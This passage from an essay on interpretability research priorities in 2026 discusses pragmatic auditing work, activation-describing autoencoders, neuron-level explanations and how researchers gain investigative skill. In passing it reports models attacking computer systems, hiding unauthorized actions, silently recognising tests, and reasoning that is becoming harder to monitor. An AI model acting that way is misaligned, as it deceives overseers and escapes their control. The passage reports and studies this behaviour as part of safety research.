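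Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk. Nanda, Engels and colleagues agree that some of the field should keep doing open-ended research, but they want more people to move towards practical work because they think curiosity already attracts more researchers to basic science than its value justifies. Gao could accept much of this argument about how the field should divide its researchers and still continue his own work.

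### Where the field stood in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 3, 2026) writes that the team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that over the past year it has turned to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

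Lindsey's reasons include a growing demand for investigations. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. When this happens, people want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the situation influenced it. The DeepMind team asked much the same questions about Gemini and the shutdown script.

But reading a model's reasoning may no longer be enough to answer them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The shutdown case was easy because Gemini's written reasoning showed why it was confused. If models stop writing out such reasoning, investigators will need to examine their internals more often, and experience in doing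 so will be more useful than it was in 2025.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The team checked its findings with independent methods, which was necessary because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. Several of its members, including Ameisen, Batson and Lindsey, had worked on attribution graphs, and in this case their standards of evidence carried over to a newer method that does not trace circuits.

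Support for the ambitious side has also grown, mostly from results on single neurons. Many researchers had given up on neurons as units of explanation because each seemed to respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. In their tests, using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

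The company Goodfire has made similar claims. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%, and that most neurons had a single describable role. Testingthewaters found this convincing but noted that nobody knows whether it applies to commercial models with unpublished designs. Neurons with clear roles would make circuits easier to read but not smaller, and size was the main difficulty with refusal.

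### What is known about the training itself

Nanda and Lindsey both spent years on the older approach and now lead teams doing something else. They know the work well, but they also have a motive to believe those years were not wasted. A comparison of researchers who trained on toy tasks with researchers who did not would be better evidence than their statements.

The researchers' careers provide some evidence that their skills carried over. Nanda went from modular addition to refusal, and then to evaluating deception detectors. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the name-copying study, and Callum McDougall, who studied the attention head that Nanda cited in the 2023 debate, both co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey went from tracing addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku to steering Sonnet 4.5. These careers show that toy work did not prevent people from doing useful safety research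 later. But talented people might have done as well after a different start, and a list of successful researchers leaves out everyone who learned to trace circuits and then achieved little or left the field.

The evidence from training programs also can't separate the effect of training from that of selection, because it comes from people who had been selected by a competitive program or were trying to get in. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda said he wanted his students in the MATS program to find out why models refuse requests, and the work on the refusal direction came out of that program. Tan studied Gemma as part of his application to the program. He followed the name-copying recipe and found a circuit that explained little, but the standards he had learned with the recipe kept him from overstating the result.

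The human auditing game came closer to an experiment, but the organizers varied what the teams could use, not what their members had studied. The automated auditors in AuditBench show that an auditor can have good evidence without using it well. This suggests that skill is important, but it doesn't show where people acquire it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop training methods against problems such as deception and sycophancy. Their methods did worse than the best methods from agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, and starting the agents with human ideas did not help. The study did not compare researchers with different training, and fixing a known failure is different from explaining an unfamiliar one. Still, if agents take over the problems that a benchmark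 can score, human skill will matter mostly for investigations that are hardest to score.

A controlled test would be fairly simple to design. Organizers could randomly assign newcomers with similar backgrounds to spend six weeks studying either circuits in small models or puzzling behavior in current ones. Both groups would then investigate the same unfamiliar models with the same tools and time limit, and judges would score their explanations without knowing which training each person had received. Some of the models would need to have nothing wrong with them, because a habit of distrusting one's first explanation is most useful when that explanation is false.
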